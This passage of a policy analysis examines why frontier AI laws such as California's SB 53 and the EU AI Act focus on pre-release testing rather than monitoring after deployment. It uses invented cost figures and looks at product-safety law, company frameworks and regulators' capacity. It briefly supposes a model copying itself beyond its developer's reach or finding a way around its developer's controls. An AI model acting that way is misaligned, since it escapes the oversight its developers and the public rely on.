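This early blueprint was therefore broader than the state laws that followed. SB 53's quarterly summaries, for example, cover only internal use. The early case for prevention also included substantial work after release. The blueprint's contributors considered monitoring necessary, and cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment and the same share agreed that the companies should closely monitor their systems afterwards.

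### A worked comparison of testing and monitoring

How much each kind of work achieves depends on how good the tests are, how quickly the developer notices what the tests missed, and whether the developer can then do anything about it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats tests as usually imperfect and represents a set of them as a function that gives a detection rate for each level of danger. A single detection rate is enough here, and all the numbers below are invented.

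Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The developer's test detects such a capability 60 percent of the time, and the developer then holds the model back until it has fixed the problem. If the test misses the capability, the developer releases the model, and each month of access brings a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, or $1 billion in expected harm.

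With the hosted model, the developer notices the problem after six months and removes the capability that day. With the open-weight model, noticing makes no difference. Copies stay dangerous for 36 months, until society has built defences against them. In both cases:

expected harm = chance of the capability × chance that the test misses it × months of exposure × $1 billion

For the hosted model this gives 0.10 × 0.40 × 6 × $1 billion, or $240 million. For the open-weight model it gives 0.10 × 0.40 × 36 × $1 billion, or $1.44 billion. The table shows how these figures change with no test, a better test or faster monitoring.

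| Invented scenario | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No test; problem noticed after 6 months | $600 million | $3.6 billion |
| Test detects 60%; noticed after 6 months | $240 million | $1.44 billion |
| Test detects 80%; noticed after 6 months | $120 million | $720 million |
| Test detects 60%; noticed after 2 months | $80 million | $1.44 billion |

The defenders' argument is strongest for the open-weight model, where the better test halves the expected harm and faster monitoring does not reduce it. In practice, monitoring would have some value because a quick warning might help hospitals or software companies prepare, but the developer still could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

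For the hosted model, cutting the delay from six months to two reduces expected harm more than the better test does. Expected harm is proportional to both the delay and the share of dangerous models that the test misses, so reducing either one by a given fraction reduces harm by the same fraction. The shorter delay therefore removes two-thirds of the expected harm. To match that, the test would have to detect about 87 percent of dangerous capabilities, and at 90 percent it would do better.

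Testing also does better if the danger comes early. Suppose that, in addition to the monthly risk, the hosted model carries a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe on the first day, because attackers have been waiting for it. No monitoring system will catch that in time. The expected harm from the hosted model is now $360 million. The better test reduces it to $180 million, and the faster monitoring reduces it to $200 million. With a first-day risk of 2 percent, the two would be equally good.

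The example leaves out what each improvement costs and the benefits people lose when a false alarm delays a harmless model. It also assumes that developers can always repair a hosted model once they notice a problem, but they couldn't if the model had copied itself elsewhere. Even so, the irreversibility argument clearly supports checks before open weights are released. For hosted models, it supports pre-release checks mainly when tests are good or attacks come quickly.

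### The objection that documents do not prevent harm

In the worked example, testing reduces harm only because the developer holds back a model that fails. If the developer acted on only half of the warnings from a test that catches 60 percent of dangerous models, it would stop 30 percent of them, and the expected harm from the hosted model would rise from $240 million to $420 million. If it published every warning but released the model anyway, expected harm would be $600 million, the same as with no test. Critics can therefore accept the argument about irreversible harm, and agree that duties should apply before release, but still conclude that the law should require effective tests or government approval rather than a transparency report.

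Defenders can reply that SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, including any promise to hold back a dangerous model. That is a fair point about developers with strict frameworks, but it is a weak defense of the law as a whole because each developer decides how strict its framework is.

A better argument for requiring documentation rather than approval is that nobody knew how to set a good standard for models to pass before release. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and warned that premature rules could entrench poor practices. An approval system built on weak tests might also give the public false confidence. If a law first requires developers to describe their methods and results, regulators can compare them and set standards later.

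That is a reasonable defence of documents as a first step, but it weakens as tests improve and models become more dangerous. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote their paper, existing models did not appear to pose the severe risks they had in mind. By 2026, even the White House had considered requiring proof of safety before release, and some legislators have since proposed mandatory government review. Anderljung and colleagues also did not expect disclosure to be enough. They thought that self-regulation by companies would probably be insufficient, and that a regulator might need powers to penalize companies or refuse them a licence. An argument from catastrophic harm better supports SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk than SB 53's requirement to publish a summary.

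### The objection that nobody can test for uses not yet invented

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so a test before release has to anticipate what millions of people will try. Anderljung and colleagues themselves wrote that testing for everything a model might do well is nearly impossible. They gave the example of users who found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step. They also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that a company must deploy a model "to a million people" before it discovers some of what the model can do. Later incidents have provided more evidence that tests missed some behaviour.

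This limits what better tests can achieve. Suppose, in the worked example, that half of the 10 percent chance comes from capabilities that nobody has thought to test for. Perfect tests for all the other capabilities would still leave $300 million in expected harm from the hosted model. Noticing problems after two months instead of six would reduce that harm to $100 million, as long as the developer recognized the new danger when it appeared in the logs.

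One reply is that developers don't need to predict every use, because the laws cover a short list of catastrophes. A tester checking whether a model can help design a pathogen doesn't have to guess who will ask or how they will phrase the request. The tester can also remove the safeguards, retrain the model on specialist data and give it extra tools, so that the test covers some of what outsiders might do later. This answers part of the objection, but testing works best for dangers that experts already understand, such as known routes to a biological weapon, and less well for a model that finds a new way around its developer's controls.

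Defenders can also say that developers should be more cautious when they are unsure. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that if an assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, the developer might restrict who could obtain the weights and monitor the model especially carefully for a period such as 12 months. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could therefore host the model first and watch for dangerous uses while it could still withdraw access. After a year, it could decide whether to publish the weights, which it could not reverse.

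## The explanation from product-safety law and companies' own frameworks

Whether or not early checks are wise, legislators rarely draft them from scratch. European officials had a long-established system for letting products onto the market, and Californian legislators had the safety frameworks that AI companies were already publishing. If both groups copied these sources, the laws' emphasis on release could come from the sources rather than from a deliberate choice. One way to test this is to look at what the sources required after release. If legislators copied the requirements that applied before release but left out those that applied afterward, copying alone can't explain the emphasis.

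### How a product reaches the EU market

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and that regulating the internal market is one of its broader powers. A law about products fits that power easily. The EU's method for such laws goes back to a 1985 resolution, and its current version, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists 30 laws that follow this method, including those on toys, lifts, fireworks, medical devices and AI.

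For a toy, the process works roughly like this:

1. Legislators set essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve. A toy for toddlers, for example, must not have small parts that could choke them.
2. European standards bodies turn those requirements into harmonised standards, with measurements and tests. A manufacturer doesn't have to follow a standard, but if it does, authorities presume that the toy meets the requirement.
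3. The manufacturer compiles a technical file with the design, the risk analysis and the test results.
4. Someone carries out a conformity assessment, a check of the toy against the requirements. Often this is the manufacturer itself. For some products it must be a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has designated for the job.
5. The manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy, which it can then sell throughout the EU.
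6. National market surveillance authorities check toys that are already on sale, and can order the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall them.

A CE mark on a toy doesn't mean that a government has approved it. Kaminski and Selbst contrast this with medicines, which a public authority assesses before anyone can sell them. The EU reasons that the manufacturer should do the checking because it knows the design best.

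Five of the six steps come before sale, so a law built on this template will contain many files and assessments. The sixth step also matters. According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the 2008 reform aimed to strengthen both the checks that notified bodies make before sale and those that public authorities make afterwards. Some product laws, such as the one on medical devices, also require the manufacturer to keep collecting evidence after sale.

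### The 2021 proposal and its stated purposes

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), described its conformity assessment as an adaptation of EU product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", the use the provider supplies the system for. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes the two groups classed as high-risk: safety components of products that already needed an outside check, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in an annex.

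Software that ranks job applicants belonged to the second group. Its provider would have had to document how it worked, show that it met the requirements for that purpose, and apply a CE mark. The provider could usually do the assessment itself. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites biometric identification as the exception, where an outside body had to do it.

The proposal also borrowed the later stages. Its Article 61, now Article 72, required providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The final Act also applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI systems, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, and lets governments assign the work to existing agencies. Finland's draft plan, for example, named ten. The explanation from product-safety law works well for high-risk systems because the Commission copied the whole template.

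### How general-purpose models entered the Act

A model that can draft a contract, write code and answer medical questions has no obvious place in a law organised by purpose. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, first dealt with this by leaving such models out. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key passage, from November 2021. Under it, general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so releasing one would not by itself trigger any duties. The duties would fall on anyone who used the system for a high-risk purpose.

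Six months later the French presidency tried the opposite approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) would have required a general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet many of the high-risk requirements. Its provider would have had to assess its conformity and monitor it under Article 61. Because general-purpose systems lack an intended purpose, one sentence provided that any mention of an intended purpose in the relevant articles meant possible high-risk use.

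A provider could have avoided these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. But if it then noticed or was told of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it would have had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse. None of the three American state laws imposes a comparable duty on a developer that sees people misusing its released model.

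The Czech presidency that followed kept general-purpose AI within the Act's scope. In September 2022, the software industry group BSA objected that the Act was supposed to tie obligations to a tool's intended purpose, but the Czech text would impose most of the requirements before release, regardless of risk or specific use.

Kaminski and Selbst trace the separate rules for general-purpose AI to ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, more than a year after the original proposal. Drafters then had to add provisions to a law presented as covering all AI. That helps explain why the final rules look like a late addition, but the Council's texts show that governments had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year before ChatGPT and had drafted a way to apply post-market monitoring to them.

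The European Parliament, meanwhile, wanted requirements to apply to "foundation models" before anyone built them into a product. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note from 28 November, merged the two positions. Most of its duties resembled those now in Articles 53 and 55, but it would have required all providers of general-purpose models to evaluate their models, not only providers of models with systemic risk. A new AI Office would oversee the models centrally. The presidency described the model provisions as containing "only very limited obligations" and expected companies to show compliance through codes of practice.

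The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept the original risk categories and added rules for general-purpose models, as A&O Shearman's *Compromise reached on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported.

The continuing duties changed between drafts. The French text applied the monitoring article, but not the incident-reporting article, to general-purpose systems. The 2023 text required incident reporting and continued attention to risks from use, but not a monitoring plan. The presidency gave no reason in its covering note for leaving out the plan. But it wanted short obligations in the Act and details in a code, so it is not surprising that the EU's specific commitments to monitor frontier models ended up in the code.

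### Whether the missing purpose explains the gap

Monitoring arguably needs a defined purpose to check a system against. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes how the parts of the high-risk regime depend on one another. The conformity assessment fixes the system's intended purpose and what counts as working properly for that purpose. Monitoring checks whether the system still meets this baseline, and the provider must assess the system again after a substantial modification.

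Ferrario imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, and the provider repeatedly retrains the system overnight for about a month. Even in this difficult case, the system's purpose is clear, so the provider can check whether it still puts the sickest patients first. The provider of a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check against, and a shift in use from poetry toward tax advice doesn't mean the model has malfunctioned.

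But a provider can also monitor for particular dangers. The French text took this approach by covering possible high-risk uses, and the state laws already define the catastrophes they cover. A developer could search its logs for attempts to make pathogens without deciding what the model is for. In California, it has to list the model's intended uses in its transparency report, but SB 53 doesn't require it to compare them with how people use the model.

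Testers can't test a model against its purpose if they don't know how people will use it, so the lack of a defined purpose is as much a problem before release as after. The EU still requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If legislators could require tests for a few severe risks before release, they could have required monitoring for the same risks afterwards. The lack of a defined purpose therefore can't explain on its own why the duties after release are lighter.

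Product-safety law helps explain who was given post-deployment duties. The AI Act puts the monitoring duty on the company that gives a model a purpose, such as the maker of a recruitment tool. This makes sense for biased hiring, but less sense when a person asks a chatbot directly for help with a weapon, because there is no company in between to notice the request.

### Defenders and critics of the product-safety approach

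A sympathetic post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) interprets the AI Act as a set of administrative tools for coordinating 27 legal systems and many regulators. Providers identify risks, apply controls and decide how much residual risk is acceptable, as they would for other products. On this view, people who expect a bill of rights will misread the Act. The Commission has evaluated the New Legislative Framework as a whole, using nearly 200 replies to a targeted consultation and 125 to a public one. It found the framework effective and efficient, though it was judging its own system. It said the framework's main weakness was its relevance to current needs, including digital products and complex supply chains.

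Many of the critics worry about fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst object that the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys, when these systems often work more like bureaucracies that make decisions about people. Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if the Act ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. These criticisms matter most for systems used in hiring, welfare and policing. They are weaker objections to rules on pathogens and cyberattacks, since product-safety law is meant to prevent deaths and injuries.

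Other criticisms do apply to frontier models. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out that product rules have usually relied on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as limits on chemicals in toys, and that the Act contains almost none. There is no agreed measure of how much help with a pathogen is too much. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that technical product standards will never be enough alone, because most risks depend on the people and organisations around a system. It suggests using the EU's code of practice for broader measures.

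Kaminski and Selbst add that a law relying on recalls allows a limited amount of harm before anyone acts. Legislators who worried mainly about irreversible catastrophes might therefore have trusted product-safety law's post-sale duties less than its pre-sale ones. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but it rests on a judgement about the risk rather than on legal habit.

### Licensing and drug approval in the American debate

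The United States had no equivalent template for AI, and in 2023 many people looked to drug approval as a model. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release, with the authority to recall them.

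That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing law. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have had to register with an independent body and, to keep their licences, run programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. All of these proposals required checks before release and continued to apply afterwards, much as drug law requires companies to keep reporting side effects once a medicine is on sale.

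Congress passed none of this. President Biden's milder executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and safety test results to the federal government. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the later state laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Little else survived in the states. New York and Illinois will require disclosure statements that resemble licences, but neither state can reject a statement because the model is dangerous. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk came closer to drug law, but the bill let each developer choose its own tests. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* overstates the similarity to drug approval when it describes the bill as prohibiting the release of models that failed "defined safety tests".

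The Stanford piece is more convincing on SB 53. It argues that the law requires companies to explain what they are doing rather than prove that it works, and places this approach in a tradition that includes securities, environmental and consumer law. SB 53 does resemble the rules for selling shares more than the rules for selling medicines. A company selling shares to the public must publish its risks, but the securities regulator doesn't decide whether the shares are a good investment.

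Listed American companies must publish quarterly accounts and disclose certain major events within four business days. SB 53 doesn't require developers to make similar updates to a model's transparency report while the model stays the same. So the disclosure tradition, like the product-safety tradition, included continuing duties that legislators could have copied.

### The companies' own frameworks

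SB 53 also had a much closer precedent in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test systems before release, publish a report with each significant new model, and protect "unreleased model weights". The transparency report and the security topic in SB 53 can both be traced to these commitments.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both used capability thresholds, meaning that the company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it finds them. OpenAI's first version rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and OpenAI said it would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.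 Such a rule naturally centres on release because it governs whether a model can be released.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The commitments overlap extensively with SB 53.

| Seoul commitments, 2024 | What an SB 53 framework must describe |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
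| Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | How it applies mitigations |
| Do not develop or release a model if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | How it reviews risks and mitigations when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Protect unreleased model weights | How it secures unreleased weights |
| Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | How it governs itself so that staff follow the framework |
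| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do | How it uses third parties |

The California Legislature acknowledged the connection between SB 53 and companies' own frameworks. It found that the major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

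The legislature's findings are the most direct evidence for either explanation, because in them the legislature described its own reasons. They also fit the law's limits, since a legislature that sees uneven reporting as the problem will probably respond with reporting rules. But findings are partly advocacy, and after the veto of SB 1047, the new bill's supporters had good reason to present it as a modest step that companies had mostly taken already. The legislature also credited an expert group on frontier AI policy, so company practice wasn't the law's only source.

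### What SB 53 left out

The biggest change is in the third row of the table. In Seoul the companies promised not to release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. SB 53 makes such a promise binding only on a developer that repeats it in its framework.

The companies' documents also covered the period after release. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, and also every three months in case people had found better ways to draw out its abilities. California could have required tests at regular intervals for released models, but it left retesting to each company's framework.

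The EU's code of practice combines the two traditions by pairing a safety framework much like those companies had already published with post-market monitoring, a term from product-safety law. The EU has a stronger product-safety tradition than the American states, and it also asks for more after release. This suggests that the tradition itself doesn't push legislators to concentrate on release, but the evidence is limited because the EU differs in other ways, including having a dedicated AI Office to enforce its rules.

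California provides a better comparison, because the same legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53. When it approved SB 1047 in August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks, and the Seoul commitments were three months old. That bill still regulated developers' conduct as well as requiring a written protocol. SB 53 dropped most of the conduct rules a year later, when the legislature had even more company frameworks to draw on. Company practice can explain what the document in SB 53 looks like, but not why the legislature dropped those rules.

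## The explanation from regulators' limited capacity

California's legislators may have dropped most of SB 1047's rules on conduct because the state had too few people to enforce them. A small office can check that a safety framework covers the ten required topics and send a reminder if one is late. Supervising a model that millions of people use every day seems to require engineers, security analysts and access to the company's systems. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, all of which produce company-written information for officials to read.

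The explanation works well for rules that would need government inspectors, but less well for duties that developers could carry out themselves, such as most monitoring.

### When regulators let companies write the plan

Regulators in other industries have also overseen companies that understood the risks better than the regulators did. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three ways to regulate a factory. The regulator can tell it which equipment to use, limit the harm it causes, or require it to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. The last is called management-based regulation.

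Rules about equipment work best when companies resemble one another and their technology changes slowly. Limits on harm work best when the regulator can measure the harm cheaply. When neither approach suits the industry, it can be cheaper to make the company find the solution, because it knows far more than the regulator about how its actions cause harm. For example, companies use hazardous chemicals in many different ways, no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles them safely, and accidents are rare.

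Frontier AI meets these conditions. Developers change their methods often, and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The safety framework that SB 53 requires is a plan of this type.

A plan helps only if the company carries it out. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, M is the company's net gain from carrying out its plan, and P₂ is the expected penalty for not doing so, or roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. The company carries out the plan if:

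M > −P₂

If M is positive, the company doesn't need the threat of a penalty. Massachusetts relied on this when it required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of the facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. If M is negative, the expected penalty has to be larger than the company's loss.

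A developer can easily lose money by doing safety work on a released model. Suppose its framework promises a weekly review of suspicious traffic, at a net cost of $5 million a year. If it quietly stops, there is a 10 percent chance that California finds out and wins the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000, so breaking the promise saves $4.9 million. If a court counted each of the 52 missed reviews as a separate violation, the expected penalty would be $5.2 million, and keeping the promise would be slightly cheaper. But if the chance of being caught fell to 5 percent, the expected penalty would be $2.6 million even on that count, and breaking the promise would save money again. These numbers are invented and leave out any damage to the company's reputation.

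Coglianese and Lazer think that companies most often need pressure both to plan properly and to follow through, so the regulator has to be able to judge both. Companies will probably write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator can't judge the planning, and they have little reason to carry out the expensive parts if it can't judge the follow-through. So although management-based regulation moves a lot of work from the regulator to the company, the regulator still needs experts. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

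### What the California Report recommended

SB 53 drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The final version, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their models and safety practices and independent parties can check it.

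Their reasons had more to do with a lack of knowledge than a lack of staff. They wrote that the science behind modern AI was immature, that there was no rigorous science for evaluating it, and that the industry was opaque in important areas. They therefore favoured policies that would generate evidence for later decisions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators: acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society vulnerable to serious risks. On this account, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. This is the most direct statement that a shortage of expertise shaped the law, though it comes from people close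 to the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports.

The evidence dilemma doesn't explain an emphasis on release. A legislator who wants to learn how dangerous models are should be especially interested in what happens when people use them. Bommasani and colleagues argued much the same, writing that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so understanding the harms that arise in practice becomes more important as more people adopt the models. They recommended adverse event reporting, a medical term for collecting reports of harm from patients and doctors. Existing agencies could act on many of the reports under their current powers, and a review of those powers would reveal gaps.

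SB 53 adopted the recommendations on use after release only in part.

| California Report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adverse event reporting, to understand harms that arise in practice | Developers must report four narrow kinds of critical safety incident; members of the public can also report them |
| Review of regulators' existing powers, to find where new ones are needed | The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other parts of government |
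| More transparency about models' downstream impacts | Not a required part of the transparency report |
| Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers describe how they use third parties; no legal protection for evaluators |
| Thresholds that could include a model's number of users | Thresholds based on computing power and revenue |

A developer knows how much computing power it used on a model before releasing it, but nobody knows how many users the model will have until it is available. A threshold based on users would have made some duties depend on what happened after release.

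The legislature copied several of the report's principles into the act's opening findings and shortened two of them. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the finding on incident reporting omits the report's point about modernizing regulators' authority. The finding on transparency keeps whistleblower protections and public information but omits third-party evaluations.

The reporting duty also narrowed while the bill was in the legislature. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. That would leave an agency with fewer reports to read, but the analysis gives no reason for the change, so a link to capacity is only a guess.

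### Staff, money and powers

In the July 2025 version of SB 53, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, who heads California's Department of Justice. The department estimated the cost at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (20 August 2025). The money would have paid for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not absorb the cost and would need new funding.

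By 5 September, the legislature had moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The Office also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it has some related experience, but AI is new to it. Judging by the timing, the department's costs may have influenced the move, though no document gives that as the reason.

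The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows what Newsom proposed to spend on the law in the 2026–27 financial year:

- **Office of Emergency Services:** two positions and $618,000, to set up the channels for incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use assessments.
- **Department of Justice:** eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million a year afterward.

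Both were proposals, and on 5 March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving them open. The Department of Justice still wanted eight positions even though another agency would now receive the incident reports. Under the same budget, the Office of Emergency Services would get three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations, more than it would get for frontier AI.

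The basic claim about California's capacity is right, because ten people could probably read the published frameworks of every large frontier developer but could not supervise those companies' models day to day.

The agencies' powers are also limited. The Office of Emergency Services can't order a developer to fix anything, and the attorney general can't rely on routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the law for having no dedicated regulator and not requiring continuous validation of models.

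New York's new office belongs to a department that already supervises banks and insurers. The office has no enforcement record yet because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. It can consider additional reporting requirements, which gives it an advantage over California's Office of Emergency Services.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. The Commission can fine providers and restrict models. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But it still depends on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026, and suggests that this may partly be due to uncertainty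 about the scope of the reporting duty.

### The regulator that SB 1047 would have created

California considered creating a specialist body for frontier AI. Early versions of SB 1047 included a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' compliance certificates and incident reports. Legislators removed the division in August 2024 but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations on matters such as which models the law covered and how auditors should work. The board would have set rules rather than supervised models day to day, although the Committee on Appropriations describes it as a board "to regulate frontier AI models". The governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 did not revive the board.

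The veto message is poor evidence for the explanation from capacity. In the passage the committee quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. A law that fully met his objection would have depended more on how models are used.

### Monitoring at the developer's expense

Food safety is a useful comparison because the American regulator was also short of staff. Under the rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe, a food processor must find the points where food could become contaminated and set a safe limit for each, such as a maximum storage temperature. It must also monitor those points, correct the process whenever a limit is exceeded, and keep records for inspectors. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration, which they call "resource-starved", visited fish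 processors only once a year and reviewed their plans after they were already in use, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved plans in advance.

The American agency had to do without advance approval, but it could require monitoring because the companies did the work and paid for it. On this evidence, limited capacity is a good explanation for California's lack of an approval system but a poor one for SB 53's lack of a monitoring duty. Developers could check the use of their hosted models and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, as they already do by default for internal-use assessments.

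Somebody has to check whether monitoring after deployment is any good, but the same is true of tests before release. Suppose a developer claims in a transparency report that a model gives no significant help with making a pathogen. To check that claim, an official needs to know whether the testers asked hard enough questions, removed the safeguards first, and used realistic laboratory tasks. A monthly count of accounts closed for attempted weapons research is no easier to interpret, since it could rise because misuse has increased or because the filters have improved. An office without specialists can confirm that it has received either document but can do little to evaluate it.

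Government testing before release would need even more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the center missed the evaluation deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the center had enough people and tools to keep up with every new model. A shortage of staff is a reason to prefer documents to government testing, both before and after release.

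The explanation is stronger for incident reporting, because an agency may have to decide what counts as reportable and then respond. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. Legislators who expected similar trouble might reasonably have written a short list of extreme events into the statute, as California did. However, this reason does not appear in the legislative analyses.

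Comparing the laws gives this explanation mixed support. The EU has a specialist office and imposes more continuing duties than the states, which fits the explanation. But the California legislature approved yearly duties in SB 1047 in 2024 despite a lack of state staff. The state had no more AI specialists then than it did a year later, and the bill left most of the work to developers, auditors and the courts.

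Capacity also depends partly on what legislators are willing to pay for. The two California proposals total about $2.8 million for 2026–27, just over 0.5% of the $500 million revenue threshold at which a company counts as a large developer. California could also charge developers for supervision, and Illinois is already set to charge them fees.

The Office of Emergency Services may find it harder to hire specialists than to find the money for them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the Office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. With only two proposed positions, the arrival or departure of a single specialist would noticeably change the Office's capacity. Difficulty hiring is a good reason to expect slow progress in the law's first years, but it doesn't explain why the law leaves monitoring to each company's own framework,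 since the developers already employ the people who could do the monitoring.

### Trade secrets, security and users' privacy

Even a well-staffed agency might not be allowed to see everything it wanted, because of concerns about trade secrets and security. In a joint letter quoted in the California legislature's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the quarterly summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. They also argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing trade secrets, rather than having to justify each redaction.

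The security concern is reasonable, because a detailed file on how people have bypassed a model's safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, with advance notice to anyone who could fix them. However, the letter objected to disclosure in general, and in particular to the summaries of internal-use assessments. The legislature had already removed those assessments from the public reporting requirements and made the summaries confidential. It could have protected monitoring results in the same way, so the documented objections better explain why some information is secret than why developers don't have to collect it.

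Usage logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain what people have typed, including medical questions, legal troubles and business plans. American constitutional law limits officials' power to demand such records. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to obtain a neutral review before complying. A law that let a state agency browse chatbot conversations at will would probably face a similar challenge.

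The idea that privacy influenced SB 53 is only an inference. The objections quoted in the analysis concern trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, not users' privacy. The constitutional problem is also smaller if the developer examines its own logs and reports only totals, because officials then never see a conversation. Users might still object to the developer reading more of what they type, particularly if it had promised not to. The EU's code of practice addresses this by suggesting privacy-preserving analysis of logs, which limits how a company monitors its model but doesn't excuse it from monitoring.

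## The explanation from industry lobbying

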